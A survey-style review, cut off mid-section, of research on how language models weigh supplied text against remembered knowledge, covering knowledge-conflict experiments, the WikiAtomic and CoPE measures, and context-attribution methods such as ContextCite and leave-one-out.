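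Answers often don't warn the reader when the supplied text conflicts with the model's remembered knowledge. In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in their explanations to the user.

Telling a model to check the passage it is given can make its answers worse. Lai and Huang told models to check whether the passage was trustworthy and then answer from it or abstain. On older events, this raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini adopted planted answers from 33.9% to 87.0%. It also cut GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained. Chen and colleagues had more success prompting Gemini to state the passage's answer and its own, find the claim on which they differed,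 and then decide. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1% with altered passages but fell from 84.9% to 67.2% with clean ones.

Lai and Huang got better results with a simpler warning, which told models that the passage might be misleading and that their own knowledge took priority. On older events, all five models adopted fewer planted answers, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point. But on recent events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the planted answers because it seldom had a remembered answer to use in their place. Li and colleagues instead trained models to judge whether a rule in the prompt applies.

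## The view that ordinary answers combine both sources

Contradictions between a prompt and a model's memory are easy to score, but many ordinary answers don't involve any. If a user pastes in an article about an airliner and asks for a description of the plane, the article and the model's memory will mostly agree, and each will contain facts the other lacks. Some researchers therefore study how a model combines the two sources instead of which one it follows.

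### How often the sources conflict

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the text that search engines return with test sets built around conflicts between a model's memory and the supplied text. They took 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had assessed and gathered up to five passages for each, mostly through Google and Bing. Annotators marked whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. About half of the passages took no clear side or contained too little information to settle the matter. By contrast, in CounterFact, a widely used set of altered facts, 97.4% of the passages that supported a claim contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B predicted without them, because the claims are false by design.

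Even researchers who try to cover every case tend to leave out text that agrees with the model's memory. Cheng and colleagues found that supplied text can support what a model knows, complement it, conflict with it or be irrelevant to it. They left the supportive case out of their main results because the models behaved the same with or without the text.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that studies of conflict between a model's memory and supplied text also rely too much on one task, answering a question from a passage. A literature review, for example, needs background knowledge as well as the new papers. But in their own test of combined use, the passage still contradicts the model's memory, and the model has to report both positions.

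### WikiAtomic

Tao and colleagues built WikiAtomic, the dataset behind the Boeing 717 example, for cases where the supplied text agrees with the model's memory. They chose 200 long Wikipedia articles, assuming the models had trained on Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o split each into 50 atomic sentences. They then gave each of nine models between 2 and 50 of an article's sentences, with the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic.

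GPT-4o split the answers the same way. The entailment classifier scored each sentence from 0 to 1, and a sentence needed a score above 0.5 to count as contextual. The table gives the contextual share for some of the models.

| Model | 10 context sentences | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 69% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 73% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73% | 74% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 66% | 69% |
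| Phi-3 | 24% | 42% | 49% |
| Average of all nine | 56% | 67% | 67% |

The models differed widely when they had little context, but with 30 or more sentences, the average stayed at 67% contextual and 33% parametric. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, lowered the contextual average. The other eight averaged 69% contextual with 50 sentences, close to the 70% that Tao and colleagues give in their summary.

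The number of unsupported sentences fell sharply once a model had four sentences of context, but it never reached zero. The additions differed in subject from the supplied facts when there was little context, and became more closely related to them as the context grew. The researchers also checked the additions against Wikipedia and found fewer errors with more context, up to about ten sentences.

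One small test suggests that many of these additions come from memory. Tao and colleagues asked models about the university protests of April 2024, which were probably too recent to be in their training data. Given 50 sentences on the protests, the models added little of their own. The test covered only one topic, and the share of added material for a subject well covered in the training data may not apply to one that is barely covered.

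### The CoPE measure

A year later, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, turned this way of counting into a general measure called CoPE, for Context and Parametric Evaluation. If an answer has $n$ atomic sentences and the context entails $m$ of them, the contextual share is

$$\mathrm{CK} = 100 \cdot \frac{m}{n}$$

The parametric share is simply the remainder, $\mathrm{PK} = 100 - \mathrm{CK}$.

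The researchers applied CoPE to six models in English, Spanish and Danish. In English, most models levelled off at a contextual share of 70 to 75 as the context grew. OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which reason at length before answering, reached only about 55. Scores were generally lower in Danish.

CoPE's results match the WikiAtomic figures partly because of how its classifier was calibrated. CoPE uses a different, multilingual classifier, and the researchers set its threshold at 0.7 because that setting came closest to reproducing the earlier results. The reasoning models' low scores are more interesting, because the calibration would not have produced them.

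Tao and colleagues suspect that long, step-by-step answers rely less on the context as they go on. Another possibility is that reasoning brings up more remembered facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that when reasoning improves a model's answers to simple factual questions, it does so mostly by helping the model recall what it already knows. The model often lists related facts first, which may make the right one easier to retrieve. It could well then include some of those facts in its answer.

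Answer length may also explain some of the gap. Thirty sentences supported by the context make up 75% of a 40-sentence answer but only about 55% of a 55-sentence one, even if the model used the context in the same way. The researchers allowed the reasoning models up to 2,048 tokens and the others 1,024. When they prompted Llama 3.2 90B to reason step by step, its contextual share rose slightly, and its answers were often less than half the usual length. This fits the length explanation better than the idea that reasoning itself makes a model use its context less.

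### Where the unsupported content appears

CoPE also divided each answer into quarters to locate the unsupported sentences, and found that the parametric share tended to rise towards the last quarter. The Boeing 717 answer fits this pattern, with the passenger figure at the end. Answers in WikiAtomic largely followed the order of the context, so a model may often work through the supplied facts and then add others from memory.

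Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found a similar pattern in summaries of long documents. They divided each summary into five parts and used an entailment classifier to score the facts in each part against the document. For Llama 3.1 8B summarizing documents of about 8,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline doesn't just reflect how people structure summaries.

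Mistral 7B was an exception and often scored lowest at the start of the summary. In most of the other models, attention shifted towards the model's own earlier sentences as the summary grew, while Mistral's stayed about even. Yang and colleagues think this shift may contribute to the decline. With so few models, this is only a correlation, and the unsupported sentences could come from misreading the supplied text as easily as from remembered knowledge.

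Models also used the end of the context less than the beginning, the effect that gave *Lost-in-the-Later* its title. The researchers measured how much of each quarter of the context appeared in the answer, and the share was highest for the first quarter and lowest for the last. Position itself seems to matter, not just the fact that Wikipedia articles usually open with their most important facts. When the researchers shuffled the context sentences for 450 questions, the distribution moved by only about 5%.

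Newer models have little trouble finding a fact late in a prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the one relevant document at five different positions in a set of 20. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7. Earlier research found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. But these questions each had one answer to find. When a user asks a model to "tell me about" a topic, the model has to choose what to mention, and it could still favour the first sentences even if it read them all equally well.

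### A recent pilot

No one appears to have repeated the CoPE measurements on models from 2026. The closest recent test is a small pilot in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), which used Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, and the older Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received a three-part question and a short piece of reference material on a topic such as UK visas or university admissions. The material covered one, two or all three parts of the question.

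When not told to stay within the supplied text, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Both models also added an unsupported claim to about a quarter of the parts that the text did cover. Mixing the two sources was therefore still common, although 30 cases written by one person can't establish a general rate.

The rate also depended heavily on which language model judged the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them for the figures above. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 25% to 56% for Claude and from 26% to 41% for Llama.

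These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose models often answered "unknown" when a text supplied only half of the information they needed. The format may explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that offered "unknown" as an answer, whereas Mohammadi's models were writing advice and had no explicit option to leave a gap.

### What the percentages measure

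The measure tests only whether the context supports each sentence, so a score of 70 can't show that 70% of an answer came from the context and 30% from memory.

A sentence that the context doesn't support may be a remembered fact, but it may also be an inference from the context, a generalisation or an invention. Tao and colleagues acknowledge most of this and describe their classification as purely behavioural. Mohammadi shows how broad such a category can be. RAGAS, a standard measure of whether an answer stays within its context, flagged something unsupported in all 20 answers that Mohammadi scored with it, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean. It counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and the statement "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

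Some unsupported claims are overstatements of the supplied text. In the pilot, many job sites prohibit bots according to the reference material, but one answer reduced this to "no". The model could have dropped the qualifier "many" without drawing on remembered knowledge.

The contextual share counts facts that the context supports, including those the model would have stated anyway. The context supports four of the five main facts in the Boeing 717 answer, so the answer scores 80 whether GPT-4o took those four from the context or recalled them. The score is accurate if all four came from the context, but if GPT-4o recalled the three it almost certainly knew and took only the seating from the context, the true figure is 20%.

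More generally, let $o$ be the percentage of an answer's sentences that the context supports and the model could also have recalled. The share that came from the context is then between $\mathrm{CK} - o$ and $\mathrm{CK}$. For topics from Wikipedia, $o$ is probably large. This range also assumes that each sentence has a single source. The context's remark about seats may have prompted GPT-4o to recall the passenger figure, in which case both sources contributed to a sentence that CoPE counts as wholly parametric.

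The researchers checked CoPE's accuracy on artificial answers assembled from ten context sentences and five sentences on unrelated topics. The correct score was therefore 66.7, and CoPE averaged 66.9 in English. This shows that the classifier can tell the context from text on another subject, which is an easy test. It does not measure how the classifier treats a fact that the context supports and the model also remembers.

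The link they report between high contextual shares and accurate answers should be interpreted with similar caution. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which normally checks statements against Wikipedia, and their context sentences also came from Wikipedia. A sentence that the context supports will therefore usually pass the accuracy check.

### Changing the text to test its influence

One of the CoPE experiments comes closer to testing where an answer's content came from. For 20 topics, the researchers made every context sentence false by swapping names of people, places and so on. A model is unlikely to have learned these false statements in training, so if the context supports a sentence in the answer, the model probably took it from there. With the false context, the contextual share fell by only 2.5 to 11.3 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell the most, from 76.3 to 65.0, while GPT-4o's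 fell from 72.1 to 69.4.

This suggests that models draw most of their supported sentences from the context, provided the classifier detects when a name has changed. If the classifier counts an answer with the real name as supported by a sentence with the false one, the score will stay high whichever source the model used.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested whether models took the numbers in their answers from the supplied text or from memory. Six open-weight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered questions from retrieved passages. The researchers then picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked again. They counted the claim as contextual if the model gave the new number and as parametric if it repeated the original.

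An entailment classifier did no better than chance at distinguishing claims drawn from memory (parametric) from claims drawn from the supplied text (contextual). Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models answering from memory and then citing a passage that agrees. That explanation can't account for their result, because they had removed the original number from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 parametric claims matched the cited passage, yet the classifier gave them a higher average score than the contextual claims, 0.33 against 0.21. The classifier seems to have failed to detect the changed numbers. The explanation does apply to ordinary use. When the passage agrees with the model's memory, even a perfect classifier would find a claim supported whether the model had read it or remembered it.

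The changed numbers also roughly show how often a supported claim comes from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims were parametric, depending on the model, so counting a supported number as contextual would usually be right for these small models. The rate depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an altered date may still have relied on the passage when the date was correct.

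A model may also follow the supplied text when it could have answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. Some answers clearly drew on both sources. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the altered number, gave the one it remembered, and wrote that the source appeared to be wrong.

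## What determines which source prevails in a conflict

Studies that found models answering from memory and studies that found them following the supplied text differed in several ways at once. Longpre and colleagues tested T5 on passages with one name swapped, while Xie and colleagues tested chat models on fluent passages. Both results can be right if the passage, the model or the instructions make enough of a difference. Later researchers varied these separately and found that nearly everything they changed affected which source prevailed.

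### Answering before seeing the document

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies mixed up three situations. In the first, the model sees only a document and a question. In the second, it also sees its own answer, usually because it has just given it. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use. This study covered all three with 9,970 calls to five models.

Most of the tests used 450 questions from PopQA, such as who directed the film *Supercock* (Gus Trikonis). A program picked a wrong answer of the same type and put it into a single plain sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In the simplest condition, the model got this sentence followed by the question. In a second condition, the model first answered the question unaided. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. For 100 questions,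 a further prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and not the document, which might contain errors.

The table gives the share of answers that repeated the false name. The last column appears to leave out answers that gave neither name.

| Model | Sentence alone | After answering first | Obscure facts, after answering first | Well-known facts, after answering first | Told to use own knowledge |
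|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When given only the sentence, every model except Llama followed it almost every time, even for well-known facts. All the models followed it less often when they answered first, though Gemini's rate barely changed. DeepSeek's low rate after answering first is partly due to hedging, since a quarter of its replies gave neither name and only about a fifth kept its own answer.

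Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a fact was by the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject, $v$, and fitted the chance $p$ of following the false sentence after answering first:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \beta \log(v+1)$$

The estimates of $\beta$ ran from −0.38 to −0.50, which means that each unit on the logarithmic scale cut the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%. Gemini's estimate is shaky, since its effect loses significance under some ways of counting hedged answers. (The study's discussion section gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, but that is its rate for obscure ones.)

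For most of the models, not knowing the answer does little to explain why they adopted the false name. With no document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they gave up were wrong anyway. But in a variant where the prompt only restated the model's earlier answer, Claude adopted the false name on 95.4% of the questions it had got wrong and 93.2% of those it had got right. The two rates were practically equal for GPT-5.5. Only Llama was clearly less likely to adopt the false name when its earlier answer was correct, doing so on 56.6% of those questions and 83.0% of the others.

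However, near-total compliance with a bare sentence is weak evidence of how a model treats a retrieved article. The sentence has no author, date or argument, and someone who writes that David Nutter directed a film and then asks who directed it may just want the name back. The program also drew the wrong names at random, so some of the sentences were absurd. One said that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Sentences like that account for some of the cases in which Llama did not give the supplied answer.

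The effect of answering first is also hard to isolate. The message after the model's answer mentioned a disagreement, but the lone sentence came with no such notice. Either the earlier answer or the notice could have made the model more careful.

### Coherence

The three situations don't explain the original disagreement. Jeripity Venkata places both the name-swapping and the fluent-passage experiments in the same situation, a document on its own, and attributes their different results to coherence, which the study never varied.

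Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) came closer to a test in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 models a false claim either as a single sentence or as a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it. Every model gave the false answer more often with the passage, by a median of 19 percentage points. This is good evidence that models follow a developed passage more than a bare claim, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coherence, because the passage was also longer. Repetition alone had a large effect on Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. When the researchers stated the bare claim twice, every Pythia model favoured the false answer 85% to 97% of the time.

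### What the task asks for

Telling the models to use their own knowledge had a larger effect than any other change in Jeripity Venkata's study. When the prompt instead told them to use only the document, all five gave the false name every time, again excluding answers with neither name. Gemini therefore consistently defers to the document by default, but a prompt can override this. Llama and DeepSeek, the two models with open weights, followed the own-knowledge instruction much less reliably. Some of the effect may be due to the warning about errors, which only the own-knowledge prompt contained.

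Sun and colleagues studied instructions with fuller texts. They took questions with more than one accepted answer and kept those for which a model consistently gave one answer and rejected the other. One question was about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. One real passage supports fishing, and another lists IT, medicine, engineering and other fields. For a model that answers "fishing", the second passage is a plausible contradiction. They also had GPT-4o write implausible contradictions. In one, the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, date from a dance party that a witch held for tiny aliens.

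The models then did five tasks with these passages:

- copy out the sentence that answers the question;
- answer only from the passage;
- ignore the passage and answer from memory;
- report both the passage's answer and the remembered one;
- answer from two passages, one agreeing with memory and one contradicting it, and report both answers.

The second and third tasks require opposite behavior, and models did worse on both when the passage contradicted their memory. The table shows Qwen2.5 14B's scores, along with those Sun and colleagues report for GPT-5.2 on the memory task. Copying is scored by word overlap and the other tasks by accuracy.

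| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, copy a sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2, memory only | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

Conflict hardly affected copying. GPT-5.2 did badly when it had to ignore a plausible passage, drawing on the text anyway. It also lost about 31 points when told to answer from an implausible passage, because it drew on its memory instead. Sun and colleagues describe this as the largest loss of any model, but their figures show Qwen2.5 14B losing about 46 points.

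Differences in the models and the texts may explain why GPT-5.2 dropped to 33.7% while GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence only 6.1% of the time under a similar instruction. Sun and colleagues' plausible passages are genuine and support an answer that people accept. A model that changes its answer after reading one has failed to follow the instruction, but it hasn't necessarily adopted a falsehood. A real passage is probably harder to set aside than a claim with no support.

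When the researchers added an explanation of why the passage's answer was right, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the passage-only task but fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the memory-only task. Repeating the passage to the same length raised passage-only accuracy about as much and lowered memory-only accuracy less.

Models were worst at reporting a disagreement. Given a plausible contradiction and asked for both answers, the five open models picked exactly the right pair in 0% to 2.1% of cases. They usually gave only one of the two.

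### Models as judges

Many studies of conflict use a language model to grade the answers, and the model's own memory can interfere with its grading. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when graders always agree. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each of them.

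One question asked whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the accepted answer was "Yes". The supplied passage gave the same answer but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated the passage, including its "yes", and GPT-4o, contrary to its instructions, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Fifty answers are too few to estimate how common this error is, but a judge that rejects answers for repeating a false passage will make models seem less influenced by supplied text than they are. Sun and colleagues switched their own tests to multiple choice for this reason.

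They also suggest that stronger judges may be worse, citing GPT-5.2's steep drop on the memory-only task. But GPT-5.2 lost points there by following the passage, which is the opposite of the judge's error. The 31-point loss on the passage-only task would be better evidence, though they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge.

### The capital of Poland

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) devised a simple test that others still use. They gave GPT-2 and Pythia models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and asked for the capital of Poland. They did this for nearly 63,000 pairings of a country with another country's capital.

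Researchers gave Pythia models prompts that named the wrong city as a country's capital. Because Pythia's training text is public, they could count how often each country and city appeared in it. The models gave the true capital more often for countries that appeared more often in the training text. They accepted an obscure wrong city, such as Palikir in Micronesia, more readily than a well-known one like Beijing. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, kept the remembered capital more often.

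Fouilhé and colleagues repeated this on their 31 models, which came from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families and had up to 32 billion parameters. They added questions about athletes' sports, book authors, company founders, company headquarters and official languages. They gave all the models raw text to continue, without chat formatting.

Larger models again kept remembered answers more often. Across all the questions, the rank correlation between size and the rate of remembered answers was 0.53 (1 would mean that the rate always rose with size). Much of this is probably because smaller models had fewer remembered answers to keep, not because larger models favored memory over the prompt. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, could not name any of the book authors even without a false statement in the prompt. The correlation was only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for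 official languages, which most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name, compared with about 0.8 for the other four subjects.

The effect of frequency appeared in 17 of the 31 models. It disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. These models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Pythia, and that text may have included even rarely mentioned countries often enough for the models to store them firmly. Qwen's training text also isn't public, so the researchers estimated frequency from general word counts, and the estimate may be inaccurate.

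Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on how often models gave remembered answers. On average, it lowered the rate by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct version of Ministral 3. On questions about book authors, it lowered the rate by 59.8 points in the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and raised it by 61.6 points in the Ministral 3 model of the same size.

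The wording of the question mattered most. With the standard question, Qwen3 32B gave the remembered capital 2.1% of the time. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" for the model to complete, the rate was 95.2%. The largest difference between two wordings was 95 percentage points, for Qwen3 14B, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80. People write "of course" before things that everyone knows, so a model that predicts text could be expected to continue with the true capital. Swings in ordinary chat may be smaller. Still, anyone who had tested Qwen3 with only one of these prompts would have been confident and wrong about which source it favors.

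### Surrounding text and named sources

Irrelevant text can also affect which source prevails. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, and the share of false answers from Pythia 2.8B rose from 29% to 93%. Most of this rise disappeared when the plant text came first and the false statement came right before the question. In other model families, the same insertion often lowered the share, by 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3 4B and 38.8 in the 3B base version of Ministral 3.

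*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models built for long inputs relied steadily more on memory as the input grew, when the text contradicted what they had learned. This agrees with the Qwen3 and Ministral results but not with Pythia's. The comparison is imperfect because padding an input with unrelated text is different from supplying more documents.

Who makes a claim may also affect how much it influences a model. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) attributed matching claims either to the user or to a document and tested 27 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The document had more influence than the user in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training strengthened this preference in both model families where the researchers could measure it. When the claim was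 wrong, models that had known the right answer kept it an average of 41% of the time if the claim came from the user and 31% if it came from a document.

This fits the episode in which Gemini 3 rejected news articles from a user but accepted the same news from its own search. It also means the single-sentence tests, which never identify a source, may understate how much a model would rely on the same claim in a retrieved document.

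### How training data sets the balance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, looked for the origin of these preferences in the training text. Like Zucchet and colleagues, they trained small networks on biographies of 50,000 invented people, and changed one property of the text at a time.

1. When each document described a person once, the network learned to recall facts but not to use supplied text.
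2. When each document described three people twice, in different words and shuffled order, the network could copy a fact from the first mention to predict the second. It learned both abilities. In a conflict it always favoured the supplied text, even over facts it recalled with high confidence.
3. When the researchers replaced 1% of the facts in the first mention with random ones, the network's preference moved from the supplied text to memory during training. Copying was now right at most 99% of the time, so once recall became more reliable than that, it was the better bet. But the network also began to lose the ability to use supplied text. Asked about people it had never seen, with their biographies in the context, it was right only 31.5% of the time at the end of training.
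4. When some people appeared far more often than others, that figure rose to 84.0%. The person of rank $r$ appeared with a probability proportional to $1/r$, so there were always rare people whose facts the network had to read from the text.

Only the last network behaved as large models often do. It relied on memory for the people who appeared most often in training and on the supplied text for the rarest. Uneven frequencies produced this pattern only when the training text also contained errors. Models may therefore stick to well-known facts when the supplied text contradicts them because training favors memory where it has become more reliable than text. The experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect in an eight-layer network, but weaker evidence about models trained on the web. Saved checkpoints of Pythia also show an early preference for context that gives way to memory, but they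 can't show that errors in its training text caused the change.

Later training can reverse which source prevails. Pythia 6.9B kept the remembered answer in 86.8% of conflicts at the end of its original training, but in only 18.3% after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. For OLMo 7B, the rate fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. Ministral's Instruct models showed the opposite effect in the capitals test, so instruction tuning doesn't inherently favour context. The training data probably matters more. In Kim and colleagues' small networks, further training on text with errors increased reliance on memory, while further training on clean text reduced it.

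This would explain a good part of the gap between T5 and the chat models. Training on passages that often lacked the answer probably affected T5 much as the errors affected the small networks, whereas many chat models were trained extensively to answer from whatever text the user supplies.

### Facts that change

Retrieval is most useful for facts that change, such as who holds an office, but there is some evidence that models are slower to accept corrections to them. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DYNAMICQA* with three kinds of fact. Static facts had no edits in Wikidata, changing facts had several, and disputed facts came from Wikipedia articles on which editors kept reversing each other's edits. For static and changing facts, they gave the model both a real passage and one with a similar but wrong answer swapped in.

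Llama 2 7B switched to the passage's answer in 78.4% of cases for static facts, 61.0% for changing facts and 63.8% for disputed ones. Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B also switched most often for static facts and least often for changing ones, although Qwen2's rate for disputed facts was close to its rate for static ones. The researchers think that competing answers in memory make it harder for a passage to get the model to adopt any one of them, although one might expect a model that has seen several answers to be easier to sway.

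The effect is modest. For Llama 2, the correlation between the number of edits and how far a passage shifted the model's answers was −0.27, so edits account for about 7% of the variation, more than popularity does. How much the model's answers varied without a passage was unrelated to the shift. Without a passage, the models answered at most about 13% of the questions correctly. Whether their wrong answers were outdated facts or guesses can't be determined from accuracy alone, and only outdated facts would fit the explanation.

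Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect in newer models and did not find it. On the PopQA questions, page views predicted resistance to the false sentence, but the number of edits did not. However, PopQA asks mainly about stable facts, such as who wrote a book, and the study counted every edit to a subject's Wikidata entry, so an entry could have many edits even if the fact in question never changed. Whether changeability matters in current models is still an open question, though Augenstein, who also worked on *DYNAMICQA*, still describes it as the most consistent sign that a model will resist a passage.

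### Whether a model has a fixed preference

Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property", and the evidence supports them. Even the ranking of models depends on the prompt. Of the five models Jeripity Venkata tested, DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence least often after answering first and most often when told to use its own knowledge. The choice of test set can matter nearly as much. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), the share of remembered answers ranged from 15.9% on one set of conflicts to 67.1% on another, before the researchers tried to steer the model.

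A figure such as "follows the context 96% of the time" therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt, type of passage and set of facts that was tested. Developers can measure which source a model favors by default in their application by testing it with the instructions and documents the application will use, but the result is likely to shift when either changes. More generally, most models are more likely to stick with a remembered fact if it is well known, and more likely to follow a passage that develops a claim than one that only states it.

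*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for scoring one answer per question. It argues for keeping the question fixed and changing only the context, which would separate what a model knows from what it reads. Sun and colleagues partly do this by pairing each question with an agreeing passage and contradicting ones. But for each model, they kept only the questions it already had a firm answer to, which left 7,250 for GPT-5.2 and 177 for OLMo2 7B. Their scores therefore cover different facts for different models, so a gap between two models may partly reflect which questions were kept for each.

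## Whether removing passages can show where an answer came from

When the supplied text agrees with a model's memory, the answer doesn't show which one the model used, and its citations are of limited help. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations did not reflect whether the model had actually relied on the cited document. Ablation tests this more directly by deleting a passage and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer.

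### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a widely used ablation method for context attribution, ContextCite. It starts from an answer that a model has already given.

1. Split the context into sentences, $s_1, \dots, s_d$.
2. Delete a random subset of them. Each sentence has an even chance of staying, and a list $v$ of ones and zeros records which ones stayed.
3. Give the model the shortened text and the question, and record $f(v)$, the probability it assigns to its original answer, word for word. The model does not write a new answer.
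4. Convert the probability to log-odds, $g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1 but log-odds have no limits, so a linear model fits them better.
5. Repeat this with more random subsets (32 to 256 in the experiments), then fit the linear model $\hat g(v) = b + w_1v_1 + \dots + w_dv_d$. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero.
6. Read each weight $w_i$ as the score of sentence $i$, meaning how much its presence raises the log-odds of the answer.

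The same runs can score a single statement within a longer answer. The method works with few runs because most statements depend on few sentences. A sentence counted as mattering to a statement if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. In 95% of cases, at most 11 sentences of a news article mattered to a statement in a summary, and at most 6 sentences of a Wikipedia article mattered to a statement in an answer.

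In one example, Llama 3 8B used a 98-sentence article to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica in January. With 32 random deletions, ContextCite gave two sentences scores of 58.1 and 33.9, and gave a sentence about the continent's dryness 3.06. One of the top two gives the average temperature at McMurdo Station as −26 °C in August and −3 °C in January, but the model wrote that temperatures there range from −26 °C to −3 °C in January. The scores therefore pointed to a sentence that the model had misreported, which a search for supporting text could easily have missed.

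ContextCite predicted the effect of deletions better than methods based on text similarity, gradients or the model's attention, although attention came close for Llama 3 8B. In tests where someone had planted malicious instructions in the text to take control of the answer, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. A planted instruction is new to the model, so remembered knowledge can't confuse the result.

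Cohen-Wang and colleagues also claim that context attribution will point to no part of the context when a statement comes from memory. A low score for every sentence in the context would then be a sign that the statement came from memory.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest alternative is leave-one-out, which deletes one sentence at a time. The score of sentence $s_i$ is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the answer $y$ to question $x$:

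$$\tau_i = \log p(y \mid c, x) - \log p(y \mid c \setminus s_i, x)$$

This takes one run per sentence plus one with the full context $c$, so 99 runs for the Antarctica article. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduced the computation by a factor of up to 300 by reusing earlier calculations, testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, and using a small model to calculate the probability of a large model's answer. On questions that combine facts from several documents, the scores from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated closely with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Using a small model is riskier for facts that only the large model remembers, because the small model may need the passage and would then give a high score to text that the large model didn't need.

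Leave-one-out also fails when two passages contain the same fact. Removing either one leaves the fact in the other, so both score about zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents when every agent has an identical clone.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle such copies better. A passage's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the passages are added one at a time, taken over every possible order, so two identical passages get half the credit each. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses these values to divide the worth of a summary among its source documents. The exact calculation is practical only for a few documents, according to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). Other methods,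 such as the one Butler (2025) describes in *ProxySPEX*, fit a model that includes interactions between parts of the input, whereas ContextCite just adds their effects.

### A fact the model already knows

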